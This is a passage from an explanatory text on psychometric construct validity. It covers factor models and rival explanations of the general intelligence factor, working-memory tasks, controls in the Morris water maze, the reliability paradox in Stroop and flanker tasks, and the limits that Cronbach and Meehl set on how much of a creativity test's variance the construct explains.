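x_i = λ_i η + ε_i.

Here x_i is the score on test *i*, η (eta) is the latent variable, and λ_i (lambda) is the test's loading, or how strongly its score depends on η. ε_i (epsilon) is everything else that affects the score. The scores and η are standardized to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The model assumes that the ε terms are unrelated to η and to one another.

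The correlation between two standardized scores is the average of their product. Writing E for "the average of",

corr(x_i, x_j) = E[(λ_i η + ε_i)(λ_j η + ε_j)]

= λ_i λ_j E[η²] + λ_i E[η ε_j] + λ_j E[η ε_i] + E[ε_i ε_j]

= λ_i λ_j.

The last step follows because E[η²] is 1 and the other three averages are 0. Four tests with loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5 would therefore have these correlations:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
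|---|---|---|---|
| Test 2 | .56 | | |
| Test 3 | .48 | .42 | |
| Test 4 | .40 | .35 | .30 |

With only the first two tests, a researcher couldn't work out the loadings, since the correlation of .56 could be .8 × .7 or .95 × .59. This is why Schimmack wants at least three independent methods of measuring a construct. With three tests, λ_1² = (.56 × .48) / .42 = .64, so the first loading is .8. A fourth test makes it possible to check the model, which requires r_12 r_34, r_13 r_24 and r_14 r_23 to be equal. In the table, all three products are .168.

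### A general factor without a general cause

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Charles Spearman proposed that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate because all the tests draw on one general factor, which he called *g*. Researchers agree that these correlations exist. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in a set of human cognitive tests. This "first principal component" is a weighted sum of the test scores. In *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (2006), Borsboom objects that psychologists often treat such sums as causes of the scores used to calculate them.

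Fitting a proper one-factor model does not settle the matter either, because other mechanisms produce the same correlations. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) and his students threw 145 dice for each of 36 imaginary boys and gave each boy scores on ten "tests" by adding up different selections of his dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 counted towards two to five tests, so no general factor was common to all ten. The scores still passed Spearman's statistical check for one. Thomson acknowledged that general ability might still exist.

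He had chosen the overlaps deliberately, but his later sampling theory did not require this. It assumes that the mind has many small independent elements, or "bonds", and that each task draws on a random sample of them. If there are 100 bonds and four tests draw on 64, 49, 36 and 25 of them, the first two tests share about 64 × 49 / 100 = 31.4 bonds, so their expected correlation is 31.4 / √(64 × 49) = .56. The expected correlations for the other pairs also match the table above exactly, because a test that samples a share *p* of the bonds behaves like one with a loading of √*p*.

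Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, regards Thomson's sampling theory as a restatement of Spearman's. On his reading, the bonds are general ability divided into parts, and the number of bonds a test draws on is equivalent to its *g* loading. He is right about the algebra, and also that Thomson never explained how a mind would use the bonds. But under Spearman's theory, two people with the same *g* have the same amount of one thing, whereas under Thomson's, two people with the same overall score may have quite different bonds. *Measuring mental capacity* compares the two models and finds them statistically indistinguishable but radically different as accounts of the brain.

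Abilities might also become correlated by helping one another to grow. A good short-term memory helps a child to learn strategies, and better strategies make her memory more efficient. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, adapted equations that biologists use for species in an ecosystem:

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_{j≠i} M_ij x_j x_i / K_i.

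The left-hand side is the rate at which ability x_i grows. The first term on the right describes growth at speed a_i that slows as the ability approaches its own limit, K_i. The second adds the help it gets from the other abilities, with M_ij as the strength of the help from ability *j*. Growth stops when

x_i = K_i + Σ_{j≠i} M_ij x_j,

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others.

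Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and drew all the limits independently, so that a high limit for memory did not predict a high limit for language. When the abilities did not help one another, they were uncorrelated. When each ability helped every other with strength M_ij = .05, they correlated at about .5 and a one-factor model fitted well. This happens because the solution to the equations makes each ability proportional to K_i + 0.2 × (K_1 + … + K_16), where K_i is the limit for that ability, so every ability contains the same sum. The sum is an index, like socio-economic status, and people can have a high total for different reasons, such as exceptional limits for memory or for language.

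*Network Psychometrics* (2016) shows that the result extends well beyond this model. Simple networks of variables that influence one another generally produce data that fit latent variable models. A general factor can also come partly from the test method. Campbell and Fiske report that a general factor accounted for about 61 per cent of the systematic variance in one set of tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, but that factor could have reflected either common shop experience or skill with multiple-choice questions.

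Data on children's development offer one way to choose between mutualism and g factor theory. Mutualism holds that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because growth in one aids growth in others. If so, the general factor should strengthen as children grow. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* examined 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90 and found that the factor strengthened only weakly, up to about age ten. This counts somewhat against mutualism, though most of the effect might occur before children are old enough to take the tests.

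### Changing the capacity itself

Children with good memories may also be more motivated or more used to computers, so a score that depended on either could still show the correlations expected of a memory test. An experimenter can test for this by changing the capacity the test is supposed to measure while leaving the others unchanged. For instance, she might show children 20 pictures and randomly assign each child to be tested after one minute or after thirty. If the test measures how well children retain pictures, scores should be lower after the longer delay. Random assignment makes it unlikely that motivation or experience with computers explains the difference.

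Half an hour of waiting may also bore the children. The experimenter can check this by giving both groups an attention task just before the memory test. If attention scores hold steady while memory scores drop, boredom is a poor explanation for the drop. Few manipulations change only one thing, so it is as important to include tasks that the manipulation should leave unaffected as it is to include the task it should affect.

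However, an effect on average scores does not show why one child scores higher than another. The longer delay might make every child forget exactly three more pictures, while the differences between children come entirely from vocabulary, because a child who can name a picture remembers it more easily. Borsboom makes a similar complaint about the Implicit Association Test, which compares how quickly people sort faces and words under different pairings and takes the difference as a sign of unconscious racial preference. Psychologists use it to measure how individuals differ, but the main evidence in the paper that introduced it was differences in average results between experimental conditions. In the picture experiment, a researcher could test each child at both delays, using different pictures each time, and see whether the children who forgot the most also had low scores on the original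 test.

### Patients who fail one task and pass another

Two separate capacities can be highly correlated in healthy people, perhaps because good schooling improved both. Brain damage sometimes impairs only one of them. If patient A scores 30 per cent on a memory task and 90 per cent on an attention task, that alone is weak evidence for two capacities, because the memory task may be harder, so that a mild general decline affects it first.

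The evidence is much stronger if patient B gets 90 per cent on the memory task and 30 per cent on the attention task. Patient A then does better than B at attention but worse at memory. If both scores rose and fell with a single capacity, A would need to have both more and less of it than B. This pattern, called a double dissociation, rules out a single shared capacity as the whole explanation of both scores, which no correlation among healthy people can do. It does not show that the impaired capacities are memory and attention. If an examiner reads the memory list aloud, patient A may do badly because of trouble understanding speech, so the examiner should repeat the test with pictures.

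Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, used evidence from brain damage to compare explanations of the general factor. Damage to a small area of the cortex tends to impair particular abilities rather than all of them. They argue that this contradicts most versions of sampling theory, as well as mutualism, under which losing one ability should impair the abilities it supports. Models with a general factor and separate specific abilities are consistent with this pattern, because they allow damage to affect a specific ability and leave the general factor intact.

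This is better evidence than another comparison of statistical fit, but a defender of mutualism could reply that the equations describe how abilities develop, and that an adult's vocabulary may no longer depend on the memory that helped build it. Damage in early childhood would be a fairer test, if researchers could account for the young brain's capacity to reorganize.

### Watching how people answer

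The same score can come from different processes. Suppose that on a timed memory test with 20 questions, one child answers all 20 and gets 12 right, while another answers 12 correctly and runs out of time. Both score 12, so correlations based on total scores can't distinguish them. But the record of their answers suggests that the second child is slow and may have an excellent memory. Errors, response times, eye movements and people's own accounts can help distinguish such cases. Chase and Ericsson explained S.F.'s unusually long digit span by working out how he recoded the digits.

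Studying how test-takers reach their answers can also reveal a shortcut that all of them use. If the correct picture on a computer test is always slightly brighter than the others, every child may gain the same three marks by choosing the brightest one. Adding three to every score leaves all the correlations unchanged, so even a perfect multitrait-multimethod matrix would not expose the shortcut. Tracking where children look might reveal it, and researchers could confirm it by making the pictures equally bright and checking whether scores fell.

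People's accounts of their own thinking need similar checks, because people may not know how they reached an answer, and talking through a task can change how they do it.

### Shared names and different names

Two tests of "attention" may measure different things. The jingle fallacy is the assumption that tests measure the same thing because they have the same name. Campbell and Fiske describe a study of 57 people by Burwen and Campbell in which an interview and a checklist were both supposed to measure attitudes towards the participants' bosses. The two measures correlated at −.10, so combining their results under the heading "attitude to authority" would have meant averaging unrelated things.

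The opposite error, the jangle fallacy, is to assume that tests with different names measure different things. In 1936 Robert Thorndike compared a test of "social intelligence" with a test of "mental alertness". In the social test, scores on the questions about humour correlated at .31 with scores on the questions about recognizing people's mental states, but at .40 with scores on an ordinary vocabulary test. The social questions had no more in common with one another than with the other questions, so there was little reason to give them a separate name.

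Schimmack gives a more recent example from research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, in which mothers, fathers and teachers rated how well children listened and how organized they were. Different adults' ratings of the same quality correlated at .42 on average, barely higher than the average of .40 between one adult's rating of listening and another's rating of organization. In a latent variable model, the two qualities correlated at .99, so the ratings of listening and organization are practically one measure. The two abilities may still be distinct, because all three methods relied on adults' ratings, and an adult who sees a child as difficult may rate her low on both. A researcher could test this by giving the children spoken instructions to follow and papers to put in order.

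## Tests of memory and attention under examination

Psychologists use the name "working memory" for scores from two tasks, even though the scores barely correlate, which may be another case of the jingle fallacy. Stone (2022), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, distinguishes a poor test from a poor construct by treating construct validity as a feature of a measure and "construct legitimacy" as a feature of the construct itself. A better test won't help if the construct is not legitimate. Random error may also have weakened the correlation.

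### Complex span and n-back

In a complex span test, a person has to remember a list while doing something else. Psychologists introduced these tests around 1980, after finding that simpler tests, in which people only repeat a list, did not predict reading comprehension. Kane, Conway and colleagues (2007), in *Working Memory, Attention Control, and the N-Back Task*, used a version called operation span. (This Kane is a memory researcher, not the validity theorist.) A student saw an equation and a word, such as "(6/3) + 2 = 4?" and "class". She read the equation aloud, said whether it was correct, and read the word aloud before the next pair appeared. After two to five pairs, she had to recall the words in order.

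The same students did the n-back task used in the training studies. Brain-imaging researchers prefer this task because they can control the timing of every item. Each letter appeared for half a second, and the student pressed a key to say whether it matched the letter two steps earlier in the 2-back version, or three steps earlier in the 3-back version. Some letters were lures, which matched a recent letter but not the one at the required step. In the sequence R, B, B, for example, the second B is familiar but matches the letter only one step back, so the right answer in the 2-back version is "no".

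Kane and colleagues found that, among 129 students, operation span did not correlate significantly with any of the eight 2-back scores. It correlated significantly with only two of the eight 3-back scores, at .22 and .17, so the tasks shared at most about 5 per cent of their variance. Random error cannot explain much of the weakness of these correlations. The 3-back score that correlated at .22 had a reliability of .81, and even if the reliability of operation span was only .70, correcting for unreliability would raise the correlation to just .29. Kane and colleagues knew of no theory of working memory that would predict n-back and operation span to be unrelated.

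Operation span and n-back both measured something that matters for reasoning. Operation span accounted for about 11 per cent of the variance in a pattern-completion test of fluid intelligence, and still accounted for 7 per cent after the researchers controlled for n-back scores. The two tasks therefore predicted reasoning for mostly different reasons.

Other samples gave similar results. In *Complex span and n-back measures of working memory*, Redick and Lindsey (2013) pooled 20 samples with 2,178 people and found an average correlation of .20 between complex span and n-back scores. An earlier meta-analysis found correlations of .30 to .52 between complex span and tests of language comprehension, so complex span correlated more strongly with tests of a different construct than with another test of working memory. N-back scores correlated at .16 with ordinary digit span and at .31 with backward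 digit span, in which people repeat the digits in reverse order.

The correlation between complex span and n-back also varied a good deal. It averaged .14 when both tasks used words, letters or numbers, and .32 when both used material such as shapes or locations. It was .01 among 26 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and .50 among 33 people from the Chicago area. Redick and Lindsey suspected that correlations are weaker among people of high ability and checked this in unpublished data. A span test for locations correlated with 3-back at .13 among 75 students at two universities in Atlanta, and at .35 among 80 people who had attended other colleges or none. The difference fits their suspicion, but with groups this small it could easily be due to chance.

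One likely reason for the weak correlations between complex span and n-back is that people recall the items in complex span but only recognize them in n-back. In studies by Shelton and colleagues, which Redick and Lindsey describe, people saw a list of unknown length and then had to recall the last item or the item one or two places before it. Scores on this task, which is like n-back with recall, correlated with complex span at .38 to .51.

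Burgoyne, Frank and Macnamara (2024), in *Which "working memory" are we talking about?*, propose another reason. Complex span is difficult because people must hold on to a list despite distraction. N-back also requires them to let go of old letters, since someone who cannot may respond to a letter from six steps back. Burgoyne and colleagues think this "disengagement" also helps people solve unfamiliar problems, where they have to drop ideas that prove wrong. The researchers doubt that recognition is the whole explanation, because their own n-back tests had as many lures as targets, and anyone who said "yes" to every familiar item would have done badly.

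### How low a correlation should we expect?

In *A task is a task is a task*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger (2014) replied to Redick and Lindsey that two valid tests of working memory can correlate weakly. A reading span score, for instance, depends on working memory, features specific to complex span tests, skill with sentences and luck. The researchers gave nine tasks of four types to 101 younger and 103 older adults, then fitted a model in which each task depends on a factor for its type, and each of these factors depends on a general working memory factor.

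As in the one-factor model, the expected correlation between two tasks is the product of the loadings that connect them. For reading span and a numerical n-back task, the younger adults' figures were

.48 × .99 × .74 × .85 = .30.

The four loadings connect reading span to complex span, complex span to working memory, working memory to n-back, and n-back to the numerical task. Even if all four links are genuine, reading span and the numerical task would share only 9 per cent of their variance. The observed correlation between these two tasks was .33 among the older adults but .09 among the younger ones, so the model overstates it for the younger group. The latent correlation between complex span and n-back was .69 in both groups.

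Burgoyne and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,272 people aged 18 to 39, who took three complex span tests and two n-back tests. The average correlation between a complex span test and an n-back test was .25, and the correlation between the two latent variables was .45. Both latent variables correlated more strongly with fluid intelligence (.66 for complex span and .74 for n-back) than with each other.

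The larger study deserves more weight, but the correlation of .45 may be too low. The two n-back tests followed the same procedure, so their shared variance includes method variance. When Burgoyne and colleagues added two other updating tasks, and one more task to the complex span group, the correlation rose to .57. Even at Schmiedek and colleagues' figure of .69, the two latent variables share only about half their variance.

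Schmiedek and colleagues also argue that researchers should use somewhat varied tasks. They estimated working memory from each of the 84 possible sets of three tasks that could be drawn from their nine. When the tasks in a set correlated less with one another, the resulting latent variable tended to predict reasoning better. They conclude that a varied set covers the construct more fully. That is plausible, but a set of reasoning tests would predict reasoning better still without measuring working memory, so prediction alone can't show which set measures working memory best.

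The statistics explain why the correlation between a single n-back task and a single complex span task is as low as .20, but they do not make the tasks interchangeable. Most of the remaining problem comes from how psychologists use the construct. "Working memory" covers holding, replacing, recalling and recognizing information, and each task leaves some of these out. A researcher with only an n-back score should report how well people updated and recognized recent items, not the size of their working memory. Similarly, training on n-back may improve the abilities that n-back requires even if people do not improve on complex span.

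### The Morris water maze

Researchers who study memory in animals cannot give instructions, so they arrange a situation in which remembering is useful. In the early 1980s, Richard Morris introduced the best-known test of spatial memory in rodents. The researcher fills a round pool, often one to two metres across, with cloudy water and hides a small platform just below the surface. A rat swims until it finds the platform and climbs out. Over several days, the researcher releases it from different points along the edge, so it cannot succeed by repeating one route. The rat has to work out its position from objects in the room, such as a door or a poster. Most rats get faster with practice, and researchers take a short escape time as a sign that a rat remembers where the platform is.

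Escape time also depends on how fast a rat swims, how directly it goes and how much it wants to get out. In the invented examples below, the first four rats remember the platform's position and the fifth does not.

| Rat | Distance swum to the hidden platform | Speed | Time spent floating | Escape time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 6 m | 0.30 m/s | 0 s | 20 s |
| Weak swimmer | 6 m | 0.15 m/s | 0 s | 40 s |
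| Poorly motivated | 6 m | 0.30 m/s | 20 s | 40 s |
| Wall-hugger | 12 m | 0.30 m/s | 0 s | 40 s |
| Forgetful | 12 m | 0.30 m/s | 0 s | 40 s |

In the Morris water maze, a drug that weakened the muscles, calmed the animals or frightened them could look like one that harmed memory. Frightened rodents often swim along the wall and miss the platform, which researchers usually place further in. Mice are more likely than rats to stop and float, and they have less reason to hurry if the water is warm.

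Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by filming the animals and measuring how far they swim. A rat that swims weakly or stops to float takes longer than a healthy rat, but it follows the same path and so covers the same distance. Distance does not distinguish a rat that stays near the wall from one with poor memory.

In a **probe trial**, the researcher removes the platform and records where the rat searches, usually for about a minute. A rat that remembers the platform's position should spend much more than a quarter of the time in the correct quarter of the pool, while a rat that has forgotten should spend about equal time in all four. A probe trial can also expose a rat that has found a shortcut, such as swimming in circles at the right distance from the wall. This rat may reach the platform quickly on ordinary trials without knowing which side of the pool the platform is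 on. But it also passes through all four quarters about equally, so its score on the probe trial would wrongly suggest that it had forgotten.

For that reason, researchers also run trials with a **visible platform**, which sticks out of the water or carries a flag. The rat doesn't need to remember the platform's position, but it still has to see, swim, leave the wall and want to escape. The forgetful rat should do well in these trials, and the rat that stays by the wall should do badly. If a rat fails with both platforms, a memory problem is not the obvious explanation.

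Passing the visible-platform test is weaker evidence, because the test is easier. A rat with slightly poor eyesight might see a flag a metre away but not a poster on the far wall. A rat that tires quickly might manage a short, direct swim but give up during a longer search. The two controls are most useful together. The evidence for a memory problem is strongest when a rat swims straight to a visible platform and leaves the wall during the probe trial, but still searches in the wrong places.

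CNTRICS's *Operational definitions of key terms*, written for researchers choosing cognitive tests for developing schizophrenia treatments, also requires evidence that a test engages the brain systems thought to support the capacity. The water maze has some such evidence. In 1982 Morris and colleagues reported that rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, had trouble finding a hidden platform but could swim to a visible one. Using an animal test to learn about human memory also assumes, according to CNTRICS, that corresponding brain circuits do the same job in both species, an assumption that controls in the pool cannot confirm.

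A later experiment showed that researchers can mistake other kinds of learning for spatial memory. Drugs that block NMDA receptors, which help to strengthen connections between brain cells, make untrained rats worse at the water maze. In 1995, Saucier and Cain reported that rats could learn the platform's position despite such a drug if they had first practised the non-spatial parts of the task. Without that practice, drugged rats may have had trouble learning what to do in the pool rather than remembering where the platform was.

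### Sullivan on protocols

Sullivan (2016) argues in *Construct Stabilization and the Unity of the Mind-Brain Sciences* that laboratories which say they are studying "spatial memory" may not be studying the same capacity. She divides an experimental protocol into three sets of procedures. The first produces the behaviour, through the objects an animal sees and the training it receives. The second measures it, and the third specifies what result counts as evidence of the capacity. Two laboratories can differ in any of these and still use the same name for what they find.

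Even within the water maze, a researcher can leave the platform in one place for a week or move it every morning. If the platform stays in place, a rat can rely on a memory built up over days, but if it moves, the rat has to learn the new position from the day's first trial and ignore yesterday's. Sullivan compares the water maze with the elevated T-maze, a raised track on which a rat chooses between two arms. Their surroundings and demands differ so much that it is hard to tell which mental processes they share. Two laboratories may therefore both be right if one finds that a drug impairs "spatial memory" in the water maze and the other finds that it does not in the T-maze.

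Sullivan argues more broadly against the philosophers Piccinini and Craver, who hold that neuroscientists can join the two sciences by filling in the physical details of psychologists' explanations. For example, a psychologist might explain how a rat finds its way by describing a system that builds a map, and a neuroscientist might add which cells in the hippocampus build it. Sullivan replies that this works only if both use "spatial memory" to mean the same thing. She cites the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, who complained in 2010 that brain-imaging papers very rarely included an analysis of which processes their tasks required.

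Sullivan recommends that laboratories agree on how to define a capacity, which tasks are best for studying it and when two tasks measure the same one. The last matters most, because if every laboratory adopted one version of the water maze, their results would agree more often, but nobody would know how much of the agreement came from the peculiarities of that version. It would be better to test the effects of the same drug or brain lesion on several tasks that researchers expect to measure the same capacity, with controls for swimming and motivation. Sullivan admits that she has only suggestive evidence that the names of mental capacities are unstable, and that a proper answer would require studying them case by case.

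The main fault in the water maze is its use of escape time to measure memory, because escape time also depends on swimming speed, fear and motivation. Probe trials and visible-platform trials correct much of this. The construct itself is flawed when researchers treat every kind of memory for places as one capacity without checking whether their tasks give consistent results.

### Why the Stroop effect ranks people poorly

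In the Stroop test, a person reports the colour of a word and ignores its meaning. This is harder when the word "green" is printed in red than when the word "red" is. In one version of the flanker test, the person reports which way a central arrow points and ignores the arrows around it. Psychologists usually score both tests by subtracting the average response time on trials without conflict from the average on trials with conflict. They take a small difference as a sign of good control over attention.

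These effects are among the most dependable in psychology. In Many Labs 3, which repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories, every attempt to reproduce the Stroop effect succeeded. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) tested whether the same tasks also rank individuals consistently. Two groups of students, 50 in the first study and 62 in the second, did the tasks twice, three weeks apart. Each test had 240 trials with conflict, 240 without and 240 neutral. The table shows how reliable the response times were across the two sessions.

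| Score | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop, trials without conflict | .77 | .72 |
| Stroop, trials with conflict | .67 | .70 |
| Stroop effect (the difference) | .60 | .66 |
| Flanker, trials without conflict | .74 | .69 |
| Flanker, trials with conflict | .66 | .62 |
| Flanker effect (the difference) | .40 | .57 |

The students differed enough, and consistently enough, to be ranked, since their scores on five scales of an impulsivity questionnaire had reliabilities of .70 to .89. Some other well-known effects were far less reliable than the Stroop and flanker effects. People usually respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right, but in a third study the size of this effect had a reliability of only .22.

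Hedge and colleagues explain the paradox by distinguishing two meanings of "reliable". Experimenters call an effect reliable if it appears every time, which is easiest when everyone shows it to a similar degree. For researchers who want to rank people, a score is reliable only if the differences between people are large compared with the error. Similarity between people therefore helps experimenters but makes ranking difficult.

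Subtraction adds to the problem. Let S be a person's ordinary speed on the task, D the extra time that conflict costs her, and e₁ and e₂ the random errors in her two averages:

time without conflict = S + e₁

time with conflict = S + D + e₂

difference = D + e₂ − e₁.

The subtraction is meant to remove S, since a slow typist should not get a low score for attention. But people differ much more in S than in D, so removing S also removes most of the stable differences between them. The errors do not cancel. If they are independent, the variance of e₂ − e₁ is the sum of their two variances.

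Suppose ordinary speed has a standard deviation of 60 milliseconds across people, the slowing caused by conflict has one of 20, the error in each average response time has one of 15, and all of these are unrelated. Times without conflict then have a reliability of 60² / (60² + 15²) = .94. The difference between times with and without conflict has a reliability of only 20² / (20² + 15² + 15²) = .47. The two response times correlate at about .90, because ordinary speed accounts for most of the variation in both.

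Now suppose that people are more alike, so that the slowdown from conflict has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. In both cases, the average slowdown is 100 milliseconds and the researcher tests 50 people.

| | Cost of conflict varies by 20 ms | Cost of conflict varies by 10 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from real differences in cost | 400 | 100 |
| Variance from error | 450 | 450 |
| Reliability of the difference score | .47 | .18 |
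| Standard error of the average effect | 4.1 ms | 3.3 ms |

In the second case, the researcher can be more certain that the effect exists but less certain which people have a large one. Hedge and colleagues' results for the flanker test are much like this. In the first study, the typical error in a person's flanker effect was 15 milliseconds. With a reliability of .40, that implies that people's real effects had a standard deviation of only about 12 milliseconds.

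Because low reliability weakens correlations, researchers also need more people to detect them. If two abilities correlate at .50 and each test has a reliability of .60, a researcher needs 84 people to have an 80 per cent chance of finding the correlation, instead of the 29 needed with perfectly reliable tests. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) adds that poor reliability weakens comparisons between groups, such as patients and healthy people, which some researchers had thought were unaffected. Measurement error widens the spread of scores within each group, so the same gap between the averages is smaller relative to that spread.

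Researchers could avoid the subtraction by using only the trials with conflict. In the invented example, that would raise reliability from .47 to about .95, but the score would then mostly measure ordinary speed, making the test less valid as a measure of attention control. A better remedy is to reduce the error by adding trials. If the error came only from variation between trials, four times as many trials would halve the error in each average and raise the reliability of the difference from .47 to .78.

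Researchers can also redesign the tasks so that people's scores differ more. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* (2023) reports five experiments with versions that encouraged people to process the conflicting information. A flanker test and a task combining the Stroop test with another conflict task each gave reliable scores in fewer than 100 trials. The usual tasks therefore rank people poorly because of their design and the way psychologists score them, and the poor ranking doesn't show that people all have similar attention control.

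### Does attention control form one ability?

Psychologists define attention control as the ability to stay focused on a goal and the information it requires, despite distraction. If this is one general ability, people with a small Stroop effect should also tend to have a small flanker effect. In Hedge and colleagues' data, the two effects correlated at .14, or .25 after correction for unreliability.

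In a 2018 study, Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer gave young and older adults eleven tasks meant to measure inhibition, the ability to suppress distracting information or a habitual response. The tasks correlated only weakly with one another in both age groups. The best model had two factors instead of one, and it explained little of the variation in scores.

Christopher Draheim, Randall Engle and their colleagues, who defend attention control as a construct, blamed the measures. They argued that difference scores are unreliable and that response times don't reflect accuracy. Someone who answers slowly to avoid mistakes may have the same control as someone who answers fast and makes more of them. Draheim and colleagues therefore built tasks with a deadline that adjusts to each person. In one version, people who got at least 15 of 16 trials right had less time to answer in the next set, and everyone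 else had more. The score was the final deadline, so it reflected both speed and accuracy without subtraction. Tasks of this kind did form a coherent factor.

Burgoyne, Engle and colleagues later introduced the "Squared" tasks, which contain two conflicts at once. *Bilingualism in Context* (2026), a study of Spanish–English speakers in the United States, describes the Stroop version. The word "RED" or "BLUE" appears in red or blue, with two more coloured words below it. The person chooses the lower word whose meaning matches the colour of the upper one. If the upper word is "RED" in blue letters, the right answer is "BLUE", even if that word appears in red. The test lasts 90 seconds, after 30 seconds of practice.

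Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025), in *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty*, object that a personal deadline measures how quickly and accurately someone can do the whole task, with or without conflict. A fast person will do well on all such tasks. In the invented response times, even if the cost of conflict in one task were completely unrelated to the cost in any other, average times on trials with conflict would still correlate at 3,600 / 4,225 = .85 across tasks, because ordinary speed affects them all. A researcher would therefore find an excellent factor that measured speed.

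In another study, Rey-Mermet and colleagues used a deadline but kept the subtraction. They set each person's deadline using neutral trials, then compared error rates on trials with and without conflict. They found no model that both fitted well and had a coherent factor, so deadlines alone do not seem to have produced Draheim and colleagues' factor. Rey-Mermet and colleagues acknowledge that a deadline may also change how people approach a task, which makes every study of this kind harder to interpret.

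Their 2025 study used no deadlines. They reanalysed six datasets of 120 to 472 people each, using a diffusion model. The model assumes that a person gathers evidence until there is enough for one answer or the other. It uses the times and errors from all the trials to estimate separately how fast a person gathers evidence, how cautious they are (how much evidence they require before answering), and how long they take to see the stimulus and press the key. They estimated everyone's results together, which reduces random error in each person's estimate.

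If poor measurement had hidden a general ability, this analysis should have revealed it. People whose gathering of evidence slows little under conflict in one task should also slow little in others. Among the older adults, nearly all of the correlations between tasks were .23 or lower and could not be distinguished from zero. When the researchers modelled general speed and attention control as separate factors, the attention-control factor had a reliability of .08 in the young adults and .05 in the older ones. But caution formed a coherent factor among the young adults, so the method could detect a general trait when there was one.

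The results were mixed. In one set of 195 people, the three tasks correlated at .14 to .31 and formed a weak factor with a reliability of .51. Rey-Mermet and colleagues also used a simple diffusion model that does not describe how people resolve conflict. However, they report that Hedge and colleagues applied a more detailed model to other data and found that the part of the model representing conflict had an average correlation of only .04 between tasks.

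A stronger objection is that the reanalysis left out the newer tasks, because their deadlines cut off the slow responses that the diffusion model needs. The study therefore shows that better statistics do not reveal a general factor in the older tasks, but it leaves open whether other tasks could.

*A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026) tested both the Squared tasks and more traditional tests of attention control. Both kinds were reliable, formed factors and correlated with working memory and fluid intelligence, and the study concludes that psychologists should keep attention control as a construct. It deliberately excluded tests scored by the difference between two response times, and it accepts that the Stroop and flanker effects may at best be specific to their own tasks. It also found that the Squared tasks correlated more strongly with processing speed than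 earlier work had suggested, and more strongly than the traditional tests did. This weakness in discriminant validity is what one would expect if Rey-Mermet and colleagues' objection is right. A defender could answer that speed tests also require attention, but would then need another way to show that the Squared tasks measure more than speed.

Other researchers have replaced key presses with hand movements. *Moving beyond button presses to enhance the reliability of congruency tasks* (2025) tracked people's reaches to try to make conflict tasks more reliable, but did not test what the new scores measure. It cites work by Unsworth and Miller, who recorded mouse paths in Stroop and flanker tests and found that some measures from conflict trials were related to attention control. Because those measures came from conflict trials alone, general differences in how people move the mouse could have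 contributed to them.

The statistics and the older tasks explain much of the poor ranking, but the construct is also in doubt. So far, tasks have formed a strong factor only when they did not separate attention control from speed. A fairer test would be to give a large sample several of the recalibrated conflict tasks, along with separate tests of speed. If reliable conflict effects still did not correlate, the best explanation would be that people control their attention in different ways in different tasks, and psychologists would have no good reason to give a person a single score for attention control.

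## Why construct validity comes in degrees

Few psychologists would call the Morris water maze simply valid or simply invalid as a test of spatial memory. Most would say that adding a probe trial makes it more valid. But "more valid" can mean four things:

- The construct accounts for a larger share of the variance in scores. Where a rat searches in a probe trial depends less on its swimming speed than its escape time does.
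- The test covers more of the construct. A set of recall, recognition and updating tasks covers more of working memory than n-back alone.
- The evidence is stronger. Two tests may be equally good even though researchers have examined one of them in fifty studies and the other in two.
- The test suits a particular group or purpose better. A digit-span cutoff that works for English speakers may fail for Mandarin speakers.

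A test can improve in one of these ways and get worse in another. If a psychologist replaces a mixed set of memory tasks with ten versions of the best one, random error will shrink, but the test will cover less of memory. A large study may also provide strong evidence that memory accounts for only 20 per cent of the variance in a test's scores.

The construct's share of the variance in test scores depends on who takes the test. Suppose that in the general population, memory contributes 60 points of variance and everything else contributes 40, so memory's share is 60 per cent. University students differ less in memory, so among them it might contribute only 15 points. If everything else still contributes 40, memory's share falls to 15/55, or 27 per cent, although the test has not changed.

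### Limits for a test of creativity

Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how much of the variance in test scores the construct accounts for, since showing that a test has some validity "does not finish the job". They thought an exact figure would rarely be possible and suggested looking for upper and lower limits.

Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a supposed test of creativity that correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. It also correlates .60 with performance on laboratory puzzles such as Maier's hatrack problem, in which people must make a hat rack from two boards and a clamp. They conclude that creativity accounts for between 36 and 84 per cent of the reliable variance in the creativity test.

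A simple linear model gives both limits. Leaving random error aside for now, let the score on the creativity test be

X = aC + bU,

where C is creativity and U is everything else that affects the score. X, C and U each have a variance of 1, and C and U are unrelated. It follows that a² + b² = 1, and that creativity's share of the variance is a².

If A is the score on the arithmetic test, also with a variance of 1, then

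corr(X, A) = a · corr(C, A) + b · corr(U, A).

Cronbach and Meehl define creativity as independent of knowledge, so the first term is zero and b · corr(U, A) = .40. No correlation can be greater than 1, so b must be at least .40, which makes b² at least .16 and a² at most .84.

The upper limit of 84 per cent therefore holds only if creativity does not help people with the arithmetic test. If creative people find shortcuts through the problems, some of the correlation of .40 comes from creativity, and the true share could be higher.

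For the lower limit, let the score on the laboratory puzzles be L = dC + gV, where V is everything apart from creativity that affects it. V is also unrelated to C, and L and V have a variance of 1. Then

corr(X, L) = ad + bg · corr(U, V).

If U and V are unrelated, ad = .60. Since d cannot be greater than 1, a must be at least .60 and a² at least .36.

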